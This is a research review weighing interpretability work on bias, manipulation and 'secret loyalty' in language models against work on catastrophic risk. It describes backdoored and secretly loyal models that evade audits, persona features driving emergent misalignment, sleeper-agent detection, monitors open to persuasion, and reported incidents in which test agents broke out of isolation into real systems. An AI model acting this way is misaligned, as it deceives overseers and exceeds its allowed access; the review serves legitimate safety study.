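When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so a campaign might struggle to hold a voter's attention for the 14 minutes a typical conversation lasted. Fading matters less if the decision comes right after the conversation, as it might for an auditor deciding whether to approve a model. But opinions on public policy and donations of under a pound are weak evidence about how auditors would behave.

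Persuasion also differs from manipulation. The models in these experiments followed instructions to persuade, and people who change their minds after hearing arguments have not necessarily been wronged. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) comes closer to studying manipulation. It looks for ten kinds of hidden intention in the answers of deployed models, including commercial manipulation of a user who wanted a cheap, sturdy car and emotional manipulation of a user who mentioned their weight. Three annotators judged the answers, and every model produced at least one example of every kind. But the researchers wrote prompts likely to draw out each kind, so the result does not show how common such answers are. The annotators also had to infer intention from the text alone.

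### What manipulation detectors may be detecting

Reading activations might help if researchers could find manipulation in them. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, to recognise whether the persuasion in a conversation worked, the personality of the person being persuaded, and the persuader's strategy (logic, emotion or credibility). They needed only about 100 machine-written conversations per class. They tested the probes on another machine-written collection and on real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

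On the machine-written conversations, the probe for success perfectly separated successful from failed persuasion by the second-to-last turn. On the human ones, it did best around the middle, where people usually said whether they would donate. Its accuracy dropped as the talk moved to practical details and goodbyes. In one conversation, the probe correctly detected a refusal, but when the speakers wished each other a nice day, it assigned a higher probability that the persuasion had worked.

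The most serious objection to using such probes for oversight is that a detector that scores politeness as success may be tracking tone. The experiments on human persuasion make this more worrying, because the AI persuaders used fewer emphatic words than humans did and owed their advantage to the number of claims they made. A probe that had learned to associate manipulation with heated or flattering language could miss a calm, fact-filled message that misleads its reader, and could flag an honest but passionate one.

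Researchers could reduce the problem by pairing warm honest messages with warm manipulative ones in the training data, and cold honest messages with cold manipulative ones, so that tone no longer predicted the label. But they would need reliable labels, and people often disagree about persuasion strategies. When Jaipersaud and colleagues compared GPT-4's strategy labels with a human annotator's, agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored the strategy probe by how closely it matched another language model.

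The probes also read conversations that Llama had not taken part in. They show that a model can represent persuasion between other people, which is far from showing that it is trying to manipulate someone. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) studies models that give up a correct answer in response to an argument. It traces the change to a few attention heads, which move information between tokens. This could matter for oversight if developers use one model to monitor another, since the monitor might also be open to persuasion.

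### Secret loyalty as the dangerous form of ideology

Ideology in a model becomes a catastrophic risk when the model secretly works for someone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls this a secret loyalty. The model advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. An online summary of the paper, *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

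According to the summary, AI models already work on classified military networks, write and review large amounts of code, and increasingly help build their successors. A loyal model in any of these roles could greatly help its principal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats secret loyalty as one route to an AI-assisted coup.

*AI Integrity* (2026) lists several actors that might try to insert a hidden loyalty into a model. They are states with almost unlimited budgets, terrorist groups, employees motivated by ideology, foreign recruitment or a grudge, and misaligned AI systems with access to the infrastructure that trains other models. If such a system inserted the loyalty, someone looking for a disloyal employee and someone looking for a power-seeking AI would be investigating the same tampering.

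Security researchers have long studied backdoors, in which an attacker trains a model to do one specified thing when it meets a trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that with a secret loyalty, the attacker instead gives the model a general goal, such as advancing one person's interests, and the model works out how to serve it. Such a model has to represent who its principal is and what would benefit them. The research agenda describes loyalties ranging from narrow ones, in which a password or other trigger leads to a fixed action, to broad ones, in which the model looks for opportunities to serve its principal in every conversation.

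Researchers have so far built only narrow forms of hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician in limited circumstances. Auditors who could see only the models' behaviour struggled to tell them from ordinary models. Knowing the politician's name helped, but detection stayed low overall.

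The closest public case in a deployed model is weaker evidence. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model having information about who made it. Without intent, the behavior is not a secret loyalty under the research agenda's definition, though it would have looked much the same to outside observers.

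The agenda gives interpretability researchers a specific question to investigate, whether the model treats one person or organisation as having a special claim on its actions. An auditor could adapt the name swap from the hiring studies by giving a model the same dispute twice, once with the suspected principal on one side and once with a comparable politician, and comparing both the advice and the activations. This works only if the auditor suspects the right principal and happens to set off the trigger. Models also have more information about famous people than about obscure ones, so a difference in activations might reflect that information rather than loyalty. A narrow loyalty that links a trigger directly to an action may leave few traces.

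Censored models are more realistic to practise on. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that withhold politically sensitive information, and tests ways to extract what they know, including truthfulness probes. The facts are available elsewhere, so researchers can check the answers. However, the censorship is publicly known, and a model that avoids certain topics may not be advancing anyone's interests in other conversations. Results on concealed goals are also mixed. *Telling FIBS* reports success with its own probes but cites earlier work in which probes failed on a model with a hidden goal.

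The main objection to linking manipulation and hidden loyalty with ideology is that an ordinary political lean is not a hidden loyalty. A model can give slightly more sympathetic answers about higher taxes without secretly serving anyone. Nobody need have put that lean there on purpose, and anyone can measure it by asking the model questions. A model could also be loyal to a chief executive without having any political lean. An overseer who finds a partisan direction in a model's activations therefore learns almost nothing about whether the model has a hidden loyalty.

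Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Even a small shift in opinion could decide a close election. This danger comes from a developer's deliberate choice, especially a concealed one. A bias that nobody directs can still distort public debate, but it doesn't give anyone a means of seizing power.

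### Character and emergent misalignment

Interpretability researchers studying character found the most direct link between a social construct and broadly harmful behaviour. They were trying to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad task, such as giving inaccurate health information, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

OpenAI researchers investigated this puzzle in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared the activity of SAE features before and after the narrow training, then steered with each of the features that had changed most to see its effect. The feature that most strongly pushed the original model towards misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that told the model to play a different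 character. The team concluded that the feature represents a simulated character with consistent traits, and named it the "toxic persona" feature.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features related to safety and being an assistant. Steering with single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering the other way returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

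A feature for a type of person, such as a villain, looks like a social construct, because what makes someone a villain depends on norms and the traits that go with villainy come from stories. According to the leading explanation of emergent misalignment, models learn such characters from text, and later narrow training makes one of them more active. This resembles stereotyping, in which people learn one thing about a person and assume the rest. If the explanation is right, overseers who want to prevent broad misalignment need to understand how models represent kinds of people.

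Later work at OpenAI complicates the picture. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, wanted to find features that cause bad answers without needing a well-behaved version of the model for comparison. Like the SHIFT team, they used gradients to estimate each feature's effect, but they compared the feature with its average activity instead of switching it off:

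δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d),

where d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activations on the prompt, and ā is their average over many prompts. The remaining term, g, is the gradient of the loss, and the loss is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability. Suppose that raising a feature by one unit lowers the loss by 0.2, so that g·d is −0.2, and that the feature is 3 units above its average. Then δ is 0.6, which estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature returned to its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed δ for good and bad answers to the same prompt and looked for features with the largest difference.

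They applied this to a model trained on inaccurate health information, and to another that endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first for both models. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% in one test and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the other. Smith and colleagues exclude flattery from what a deception detector should look for, but this result suggests that flattery and wider misbehaviour can have a common cause.

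However, the shared feature may not represent a character. It was most active on long political arguments, it promoted words such as "outrage" and "revolt", and steering with it produced inflammatory text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. It could be a feature for heated language that also affects other behaviour, so the objection about tone applies here too. It is also unclear how relevant a loud, villainous character is to the cases overseers fear most, because a model quietly waiting for an opportunity would have good reason to sound like a pleasant assistant.

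These arguments don't show that ordinary prejudice has a comparable route to catastrophe. A model that marks down disabled applicants can hurt many people, but the harm does not help the model escape control or help anyone take power. A government could use a prejudiced model to persecute a minority, but the government would then be the main danger. The persona findings would be more relevant to prejudice if training a model to discriminate brought out the same harmful character. Researchers could test this by training a model only on discriminatory hiring decisions and checking whether it misbehaves elsewhere. The hiring studies give some reason to doubt that it would, since they found racial gaps in popular commercial assistants that people use every day without encountering that character.

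| Construct | Route to catastrophe | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Gives its controller outsized influence, or lets a model win over its auditors | Strong for short-term persuasion, weak for lasting effects and for detection in activations |
| Secret loyalty | Helps a state, executive or politician take power | Narrow versions exist in small models; xAI called the closest deployed case unintended |
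| Harmful character | Narrow training leads to misbehaviour in many areas | Good for steering in several models, weak for any link to covert plans |
| Ordinary political lean | None unless someone directs it | Good that leans exist, little that they lead to catastrophe |
| Ordinary prejudice | None comparable | Good for unfair treatment, little for catastrophe |

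## The case that this work takes scarce effort from catastrophic risk

If ordinary prejudice has no route to catastrophe, people who worry mainly about catastrophe may ask why anyone in their field should look for it inside models. They can agree that biased hiring is wrong and that someone should fix it. Their complaint would be that researchers who could be learning to catch a deceptive model are doing something else. It has four premises:

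1. Few people have the skills to do this research.
2. Catastrophic risk from AI is urgent.
3. Finding social constructs such as race or ideology inside models does little to reduce that risk.
4. The people doing it would otherwise do something that reduces the risk more.

The argument needs all four. If a researcher who stopped studying race in hiring models would study race in lending models instead, catastrophic-risk oversight would gain nothing. How much the work takes from oversight depends on what the researcher would otherwise have done with the time.

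### An argument assembled from broader claims

No prominent author seems to have made this argument about research on bias or ideology inside models. A critic has to build it from broader claims about priorities, and the people who made those claims might not agree with it.

The reverse complaint, which is much better known, is that a focus on unlikely but extreme risks takes funding, talent and attention from harms that marginalised communities already suffer. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Both complaints assume that effort spent on one problem is lost to the other.

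*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes an argument close to the diversion argument, but about public advocacy. It imagines an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, and who keeps posting about zoning reform between television appearances. Her audience starts to treat the asteroid as one more political cause. Someone could extend this argument to laboratories that list bias next to deception among their safety concerns, but a technical paper on hiring models is very different from a public campaign.

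*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing human extinction and leaves out many other social issues. Critch and Krueger also wrote that they were not trying to establish existential safety as an overriding ethical priority, so the omission of bias from their agenda does not imply that they thought studying it was a waste of time.

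The same caution applies to governments. In February 2025 the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair that his department was handling bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. A minister could divide the work between organisations in this way while thinking both parts deserve money. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics of the change, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

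### Urgency and official priorities

Events in 2026 made the premise about urgency easier to accept. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

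The incidents are weaker evidence about how researchers should spend their time. METR concluded that the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand how the test was scored. Better isolation of test environments, which is work for security engineers, might have prevented some of these break-ins. A critic who cites the incidents still has to explain why an interpretability researcher should move from studying race to studying deception.

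The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 11 countries, gives the critic more specific support. It treats loss of control as a risk that needs its own assessment methods, and calls for faster investment in safety research. It suggests that interpretability might be used to find and change representations of "harmful concepts such as deception or malice". It has no research area for bias or fairness, although it includes inequality and polarisation among the effects that field tests should measure.

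However, the *Singapore Consensus* also lists psychological manipulation among dangerous capabilities and persuasion among the abilities that could help a system escape control. A critic can therefore use it to object to work on race, gender and ordinary political leanings, but not to work on every social construct. The document, which predates the 2026 incidents, also reports that experts disagree widely about whether a loss of control within the next several years is implausible or likely. Someone who thinks it implausible will see less urgency.

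### Whether the work contributes little

Bias research could help oversight indirectly, as practice for catching deception, if enough of its lessons carry over. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023) offers a more direct reply, arguing that unfair AI could contribute to the collapse of society if people delegate too many critical functions to it. On this view, AI that is already commonplace poses the danger, even if no system has hostile goals.

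This reply is a stronger reason to make important systems fair than to look for race inside them. An employer or a government could also reduce unfairness by changing a system's training data, auditing its decisions or not using it. The reply describes a possibility without estimating how likely it is. The paper says that misaligned AI deserves significant attention too, so it does not rank fairness above the work the critic wants to protect.

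The critic can respond that a study designed for two purposes serves both badly. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, makes this objection to interpretability in general. He thinks its supporters pursue too many objectives at once and would do better to pursue each one separately. Applied to bias research, this means that people who want fair hiring should look for the easiest way to achieve it, while those who want to catch deception should study that instead of bias.

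The hiring study by Karvonen and Marks partly supports his view. Most of its tests cover what an employer would want to know, and the experiment closest to oversight is in an appendix. A team interested only in oversight would probably have put more work into that experiment. But the main result was useful for both fairness and oversight without extra work. The edit closed the gap in interview rates, which also showed that the method can change a decision for the expected reason.

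### The same doubts apply to deception research

If everyone who studies bias inside models switched to studying deception with the same tools, as the critic wants, the benefit would depend on whether those tools work on deception. Several authors who worry about misplaced effort doubt that they do.

Segerie argues that other methods would work better than interpretability for almost everything people want to use it for, especially catching deception. He cites AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels would help against deception. Segerie judged that the field had reached level two.

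Hubinger also pointed out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but might still seize it if an opportunity came. This is less of a problem for bias research, because a model that uses race to reject an applicant has to use it while making the decision.

Segerie suggested other ways to study deception. Researchers can attack a model with difficult prompts, check its answers for inconsistencies, or build small deceptive models to study what makes them deceive. He predicted that if a company found deception in one of its models, it would more likely have found it by prompting than by interpretability alone.

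Some of this argument is now out of date. Segerie wrote in 2023 that interpretability had not yet taught anyone anything about deception. Barez and colleagues describe a later result on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors. Standard behavioural tests missed the hidden behaviour, but researchers could detect it in the models' activations. Because the behaviour was planted, the result does not show that the same method would catch deception that arose by accident, but it is evidence against the claim that interpretability never helps.

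AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, makes a more recent case for putting less effort into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its individual parts. The commentary compares this to forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the air. It describes a project on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained less of what the model did. The commentary also notes that Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

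The commentary instead recommends representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Its author has used that approach and so has a stake in recommending it. If the commentary is right, its argument counts against some bias research and supports the rest. The SHIFT experiment depended on sparse autoencoders, while the hiring study's edit used directions made by subtracting averages, the kind of method the commentary recommends. The criticism distinguishes between methods, and researchers use both kinds to study deception as well as bias.

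Barez and colleagues warn that one risk of mechanistic interpretability is that heavy spending on it could delay protections that work sooner, such as safety training and checks on a model's behaviour. The most detailed methods are also expensive. Training one kind of tool on a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing time, and the largest models are far bigger. Barez and colleagues recommend investing in several approaches and estimating, before any large project, how much safety the same resources would buy elsewhere. No one seems to have published such an estimate for bias research.

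A critic can accept all of this and conclude that the effort should go to behavioural checks, security or safety training. That position is consistent, but it is also an objection to most interpretability research, including the search for deception. If the tools are poor, moving researchers from work on race to work on lying gains little. Bias research might even be the better use of poor tools, because researchers can easily discover that a tool has failed when they know the right answer.

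A more moderate view is that an imperfect tool can still be worth having. A probe that makes different mistakes from a human reviewer can catch cases the reviewer misses, and it takes few resources to run once built. This favours some interpretability research on both bias and deception, but it does not settle how to divide people between them.

### Whether the two kinds of research compete for people

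The diversion argument depends on the assumption that a month spent on bias is a month lost to catastrophic risk. This is nearly true for an individual, whose time is limited, but for a whole field it depends on who does the work, who pays for it, and what they would do instead.

Roytburg and Miller provide the most detailed evidence on who does the work. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists to classify 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. They report that 83.1% of co-author collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

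This suggests two separate groups, in which case stopping work in one would do little for the other. But the same study found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Both results can hold only because Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these mixed authors out of the first calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Collaborations stayed within the group 73.5% of the time for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, which gives exactly 83.1% overall if every collaboration counts as safety with safety, ethics with ethics, or one with the other.

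The 51% is probably too high an estimate of how many people work seriously on both subjects, because one stray keyword in one paper is enough to classify an author as mixed. Still, many researchers seem able to choose between the two, and for them the trade-off could be real.

The number of mixed papers gives a rough idea of how much effort this work takes. A paper on locating race inside a language model would probably match keywords from both lists and so be among the 609 mixed papers, which make up about 17% of all papers with any safety keyword. Most mixed papers are presumably about something else, so the real share is likely to be much smaller. However, the count leaves out preprints and company reports, where a lot of interpretability research first appears.

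Skills limit how easily researchers could move from ethics to safety work. An expert in interviewing rejected job applicants, for example, would need years of retraining to build a deception probe. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared 2,182 safety papers with 4,226 ethics papers and found that interpretability was the largest part of safety research, at 34.9%. It also found that 93.8% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 68.5% of the ethics papers, and that only about 1% of the safety papers studied people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that work with the people whom AI affects, and work on fairness across combinations of traits such as race and gender, appeared only in the ethics papers it reviewed.

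Interpretability researchers who happen to use bias as their example, such as Karvonen, could switch to catastrophic risk most easily. After the hiring study, he worked on tools for auditing models, which Barez and colleagues discuss. His work on both subjects is evidence that they compete for researchers' time, but also that skills may carry over from one to the other.

Money is harder to trace, but the UK's decision to drop bias from its institute's work is a small test of whether ending such research frees staff or money for other subjects. The government said the institute's work would not change, and the institute's chair said it had focused on security from the start. If so, dropping bias freed very little effort. Kyle described the fairness programmes as separate, so cutting them would not automatically have paid for research on catastrophic risk. Private funders may behave differently,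 and no one seems to have measured whether a grant for one kind of research reduces grants for the other.

The evidence about public attention is better. In survey experiments published in *PNAS*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. This counts against the distraction argument as a claim about the public. The experiments don't show how researchers divide their time, and they didn't test whether attention to bias lowers concern about catastrophe.

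The total amount of effort can also grow. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, under a definition broad enough to include work on bias. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed published safety research and found that much of it, including work on interpretability, deals with problems in current systems. They warn that presenting safety as mainly about existential risk may put off researchers who care about it for other reasons. If they are right, bias research could bring people into interpretability who later work on deception. The essay about the astronomer implies instead that a second cause takes support away from the first. Neither the review nor the essay measures the effect on recruitment.

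### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on each assumption. Suppose a study of bias takes 2 months and a study of deception takes 8, because answers about deception are harder to check. Suppose also that the deception study yields one unit of knowledge about deception and the bias study yields t units, where t is the share of its findings that transfers to deception.

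The bias study then teaches t/2 units per month about deception, and the deception study teaches 1/8. The bias study teaches more per month if

t/2 > 1/8, or t > 1/4.

If half the lesson transfers, we learn twice as much per month from the bias study as from the deception study. If a tenth transfers, we learn less than half as much. The two are equal when a quarter transfers, which is the ratio of the months of work they take (2/8). This threshold changes if the work or benefit of either study changes. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

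| Assumption | Share that must transfer |
|---|---|
| The original example | 25% |
| Half of all deception studies end without a usable answer | 12.5% |
| Only one in five bias researchers would otherwise study deception | 5% |
| The alternative is other safety work worth three times as much per month as the deception study | 75% |

The third row quantifies the rivalry. If four of the five researchers would not have worked on deception anyway, a 2-month bias study takes an average of only 0.4 months away from deception research. The last row gives the view of someone who agrees with Segerie. Very little bias research would pass that test, but the deception study would fail it too, since by assumption the alternative is worth three times as much.

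Among other things, the calculation leaves out that later bias studies repeat some of the lessons of earlier ones, so researchers do not learn four times as much from four studies as from one. If they learn 0.5 units from the first and half as much from each later study as from the one before, they learn about 0.94 units from four studies in 8 months, slightly less than from a single deception study. A field could therefore have good reason to do some bias research and then stop.

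The order of the studies can also matter. Suppose a team first spends 2 months on a bias study that finds the faults in a new tool, and this shortens its deception study from 8 months to 5. The two studies together take 7 months, a month less than the deception study would have taken alone, even if the team learned nothing directly about deception from the bias study.

A bias study can also do harm. If a method works on race but fails on deception, overseers who trust it because of the first result may miss a dangerous model. In that case t is negative, and doing the study quickly is no advantage. The calculation also leaves out the value of fairer treatment for the people these systems judge, which is many researchers' main reason for doing the work.

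Automated researchers could reduce the human effort this work takes. Barez and colleagues describe AI agents that choose and run interpretability tools without human help, using the example of a model that conceals a gender bias. The agent trains a probe for gender, turns the probe into a steering direction, and tests whether the model uses that direction in its answers. But Barez and colleagues also report that giving such agents activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, has not clearly improved the agents' audits.

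If agents become good at this, they will probably speed up bias studies first, because software can check the results by swapping names and counting decisions. If the bias study took a week while the deception study still took 8 months, the threshold would fall to about 3%. If agents later cut the deception study to a week as well, the bias study would have to teach as much about deception as the deception study itself. But researchers could then run both, and they would instead be short of computing time and of people able to tell whether an agent's findings about deception were correct.

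## The case that fairness is reason enough

Many researchers think that fairer treatment of the people AI systems judge is reason enough to look for bias inside models. In their view, stopping a hiring model from marking down disabled applicants is useful even if nobody learns anything about deception from the method.

### Harms that are already happening

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four rejected the letter three days later in a statement on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They wrote that the harms from AI "are real and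 present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". Their examples included the exploitation of workers, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The statement also called the risks in the letter hypothetical, which is harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face. But the case for fairness research doesn't depend on that claim. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has said that other issues will cease to matter once we are all extinct. That is true, but they matter until then, because a patient whom a biased health algorithm overlooks this year is worse off whatever AI does later.

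*Whose Safety?* makes the more ambitious argument that people call a harm "catastrophe" or "bias" depending on who suffers it, not how severe it is. It draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he were all of humanity. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others studied harm caused by safety measures themselves, such as toxic-language filters that disadvantage speakers of African American English. Most AI companies' frameworks for extreme risks also have no threshold for discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it.

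These counts show how researchers label racial harm but not why they choose those labels. The study coded only titles and abstracts, and a researcher might write "bias" because fairness conferences use that word. Researchers who reserved "catastrophe" for events that kill a very large number of people would produce much the same pattern without caring less about anyone. The argument is more convincing about the safety measures, since people who build a filter to prevent harm have an obvious reason to care if that filter causes harm.

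### The complaint about practice material

People who think fairness is reason enough may dislike seeing bias described as practice for something more important. They could complain that researchers use an injustice other people suffer as a test case, because the answers are easy to check, and drop the subject once they have learned what they wanted.

The closest published complaint is about AI ethics, not interpretability. Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, criticised "parachute research", in which scientists drop into marginalised communities, take data or survey answers, and leave. She argued that a field marginalises these communities further when it uses their pain to advance the careers of more powerful people. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), an interview study about a predictive policing tool, reports the same objection from a respondent, who said, "Our community is exploited,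 often by academia." The researchers had not paid their interviewees, and acknowledged that they could not give back as much as they had received.

Karvonen and Marks took much less from people in the hiring study, because they changed names on résumés and did not need to interview anyone from the groups those names suggest. The complaint is more serious when it concerns which problems researchers choose and when they stop studying them. Someone who studies bias only to learn about deception has reason to stop when new studies teach them nothing more about it, which could happen long before employers fix their models. They also have reason to choose biases that are easy to check over those that do the most damage. A researcher looking for a convenient test would probably not start with the case Gebru describes, in which the Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software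 translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

The natural reply is that a working correction helps people whatever the motive behind it. An applicant who gets a fair hearing is no worse off if the person who fixed the model was worried about deception. The motives can also mix, as in Karvonen and Marks's study. Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy, which has funded a lot of work on catastrophic risk, yet he and Marks call biased hiring an urgent problem and advise practitioners to consider correcting it inside the model.

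This reply has limits, because a correction helps nobody until someone deploys it, and it can make a harmful system more effective. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) points out that teams collect images of racial minorities to make image recognition less biased, and that the improved systems can then support predictive policing, which harms minority communities. Gebru adds that few people in the field ask whether some technologies should exist.

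The models in the hiring study favoured Black and female candidates, so closing the gaps would mostly help White and male candidates. Those candidates also have a claim to fair treatment, but a researcher can't answer a complaint about marginalised communities by pointing to a correction that mostly helps other people.

### Methods that fairness researchers developed first

Safety researchers already owe some of their methods to people who were trying to reduce bias. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. As Gebru recounts, embeddings trained on Google News completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues found the direction that pairs such as "she" and "he" had in common, and removed it from words that should be neutral:

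w′ = w − (w·g)g,

where w is the word's list of numbers and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. This is the same calculation as ablation, applied to words instead of a language model's activations.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that the correction hid some of the bias without removing it. Words with similar stereotypes still clustered together, so a classifier could recover much of it. The following year, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues responded with a method that repeats the removal. They trained a classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it used, and trained another on what was left, continuing until a linear classifier could no longer predict gender. They tested this on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies later used for SHIFT. Boxo and colleagues used the same kind of loop to count directions for deception.

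In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 using causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the paths through which a cause produces its effect. They compared a sentence about a nurse with the same sentence about a man, and measured how the model's preference for "she" over "he" changed. They then ran the nurse sentence again but gave one component the value it had in the other sentence, so any change in the pronoun preference had to pass through that component. They found that a small part of the network carried much of the effect. Researchers later used similar swaps to find where models store facts, and the technique is now common in interpretability.

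Fairness researchers built on existing techniques, namely arithmetic on word embeddings and mediation analysis, to develop useful methods. They did so because they wanted to fix bias, not because anyone had asked them to practise for detecting deception.

Today most of this work happens in safety research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* lists sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis among the methods found only in safety papers. *Whose Safety?* reports that 37.6% of safety papers (about 820) analyse model internals, compared with 2.2% of ethics papers (about 93).

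### What an outcome audit can settle

Fairness researchers may rarely look inside models because they rarely need to. An outcome audit, which compares a system's decisions across groups, works on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see. It also measures whether people got the interview, which is what a job applicant cares about.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argues that solving a problem such as unfairness need not involve interpretability, and that people who insist on it mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. The review also reports complaints that researchers leave out comparisons with simpler methods. The hiring study, for example, left out a comparison with fine-tuning.

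An outcome audit can still miss discrimination if the auditor compares the wrong groups. Gebru recalls a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, so the court saw no discrimination against either group. But the secretarial jobs went to White women and the factory jobs to men, which left Black women with neither. An auditor can catch this by comparing combinations of race and gender. Looking inside the model would not automatically help, because an edit that removes one direction for race and another for gender could miss a pattern specific to Black women.

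### What the law would ask for

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) explains two doctrines in American discrimination law. Disparate impact covers neutral-looking practices that produce unjustified gaps between groups. Disparate treatment covers intentional or direct discrimination, and people often take it to mean that an algorithm must not use race or gender as an input.

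A disparate-impact claim starts from a gap in outcomes. An employer can defend the gap by showing a business need, but must stop using the hiring tool if a less discriminatory one would meet the same need. An activation edit might provide that alternative. The edit barely reduced Mistral Small's general ability, so a rejected applicant could argue that an employer using that model had a fairer option. An employer using the smaller Gemma-3, which lost much more ability, would have a better defence. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, but applicants can still sue employers under the doctrine.

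Activation evidence is more directly relevant to disparate treatment. A language model can infer race from the name of a college, so race can affect its decision even when the input omits it. An experiment that changes only the model's internal representation of race could show that the model uses it. The remedy, an affine edit, might itself face a legal challenge. It applies one formula to everyone but moves candidates in opposite directions depending on the race the model has inferred, which an opponent could call treatment by race.

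The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems that screen and evaluate job applicants as high-risk. According to National Law Review's *EU Nears Approval of Agreement to Delay Rules for AI Use* (2026), employers will have to tell workers about such systems, provide human oversight, keep logs, and monitor for discriminatory impacts. None of these duties requires examining a model's activations, and an employer could monitor for discriminatory impacts by comparing outcomes.

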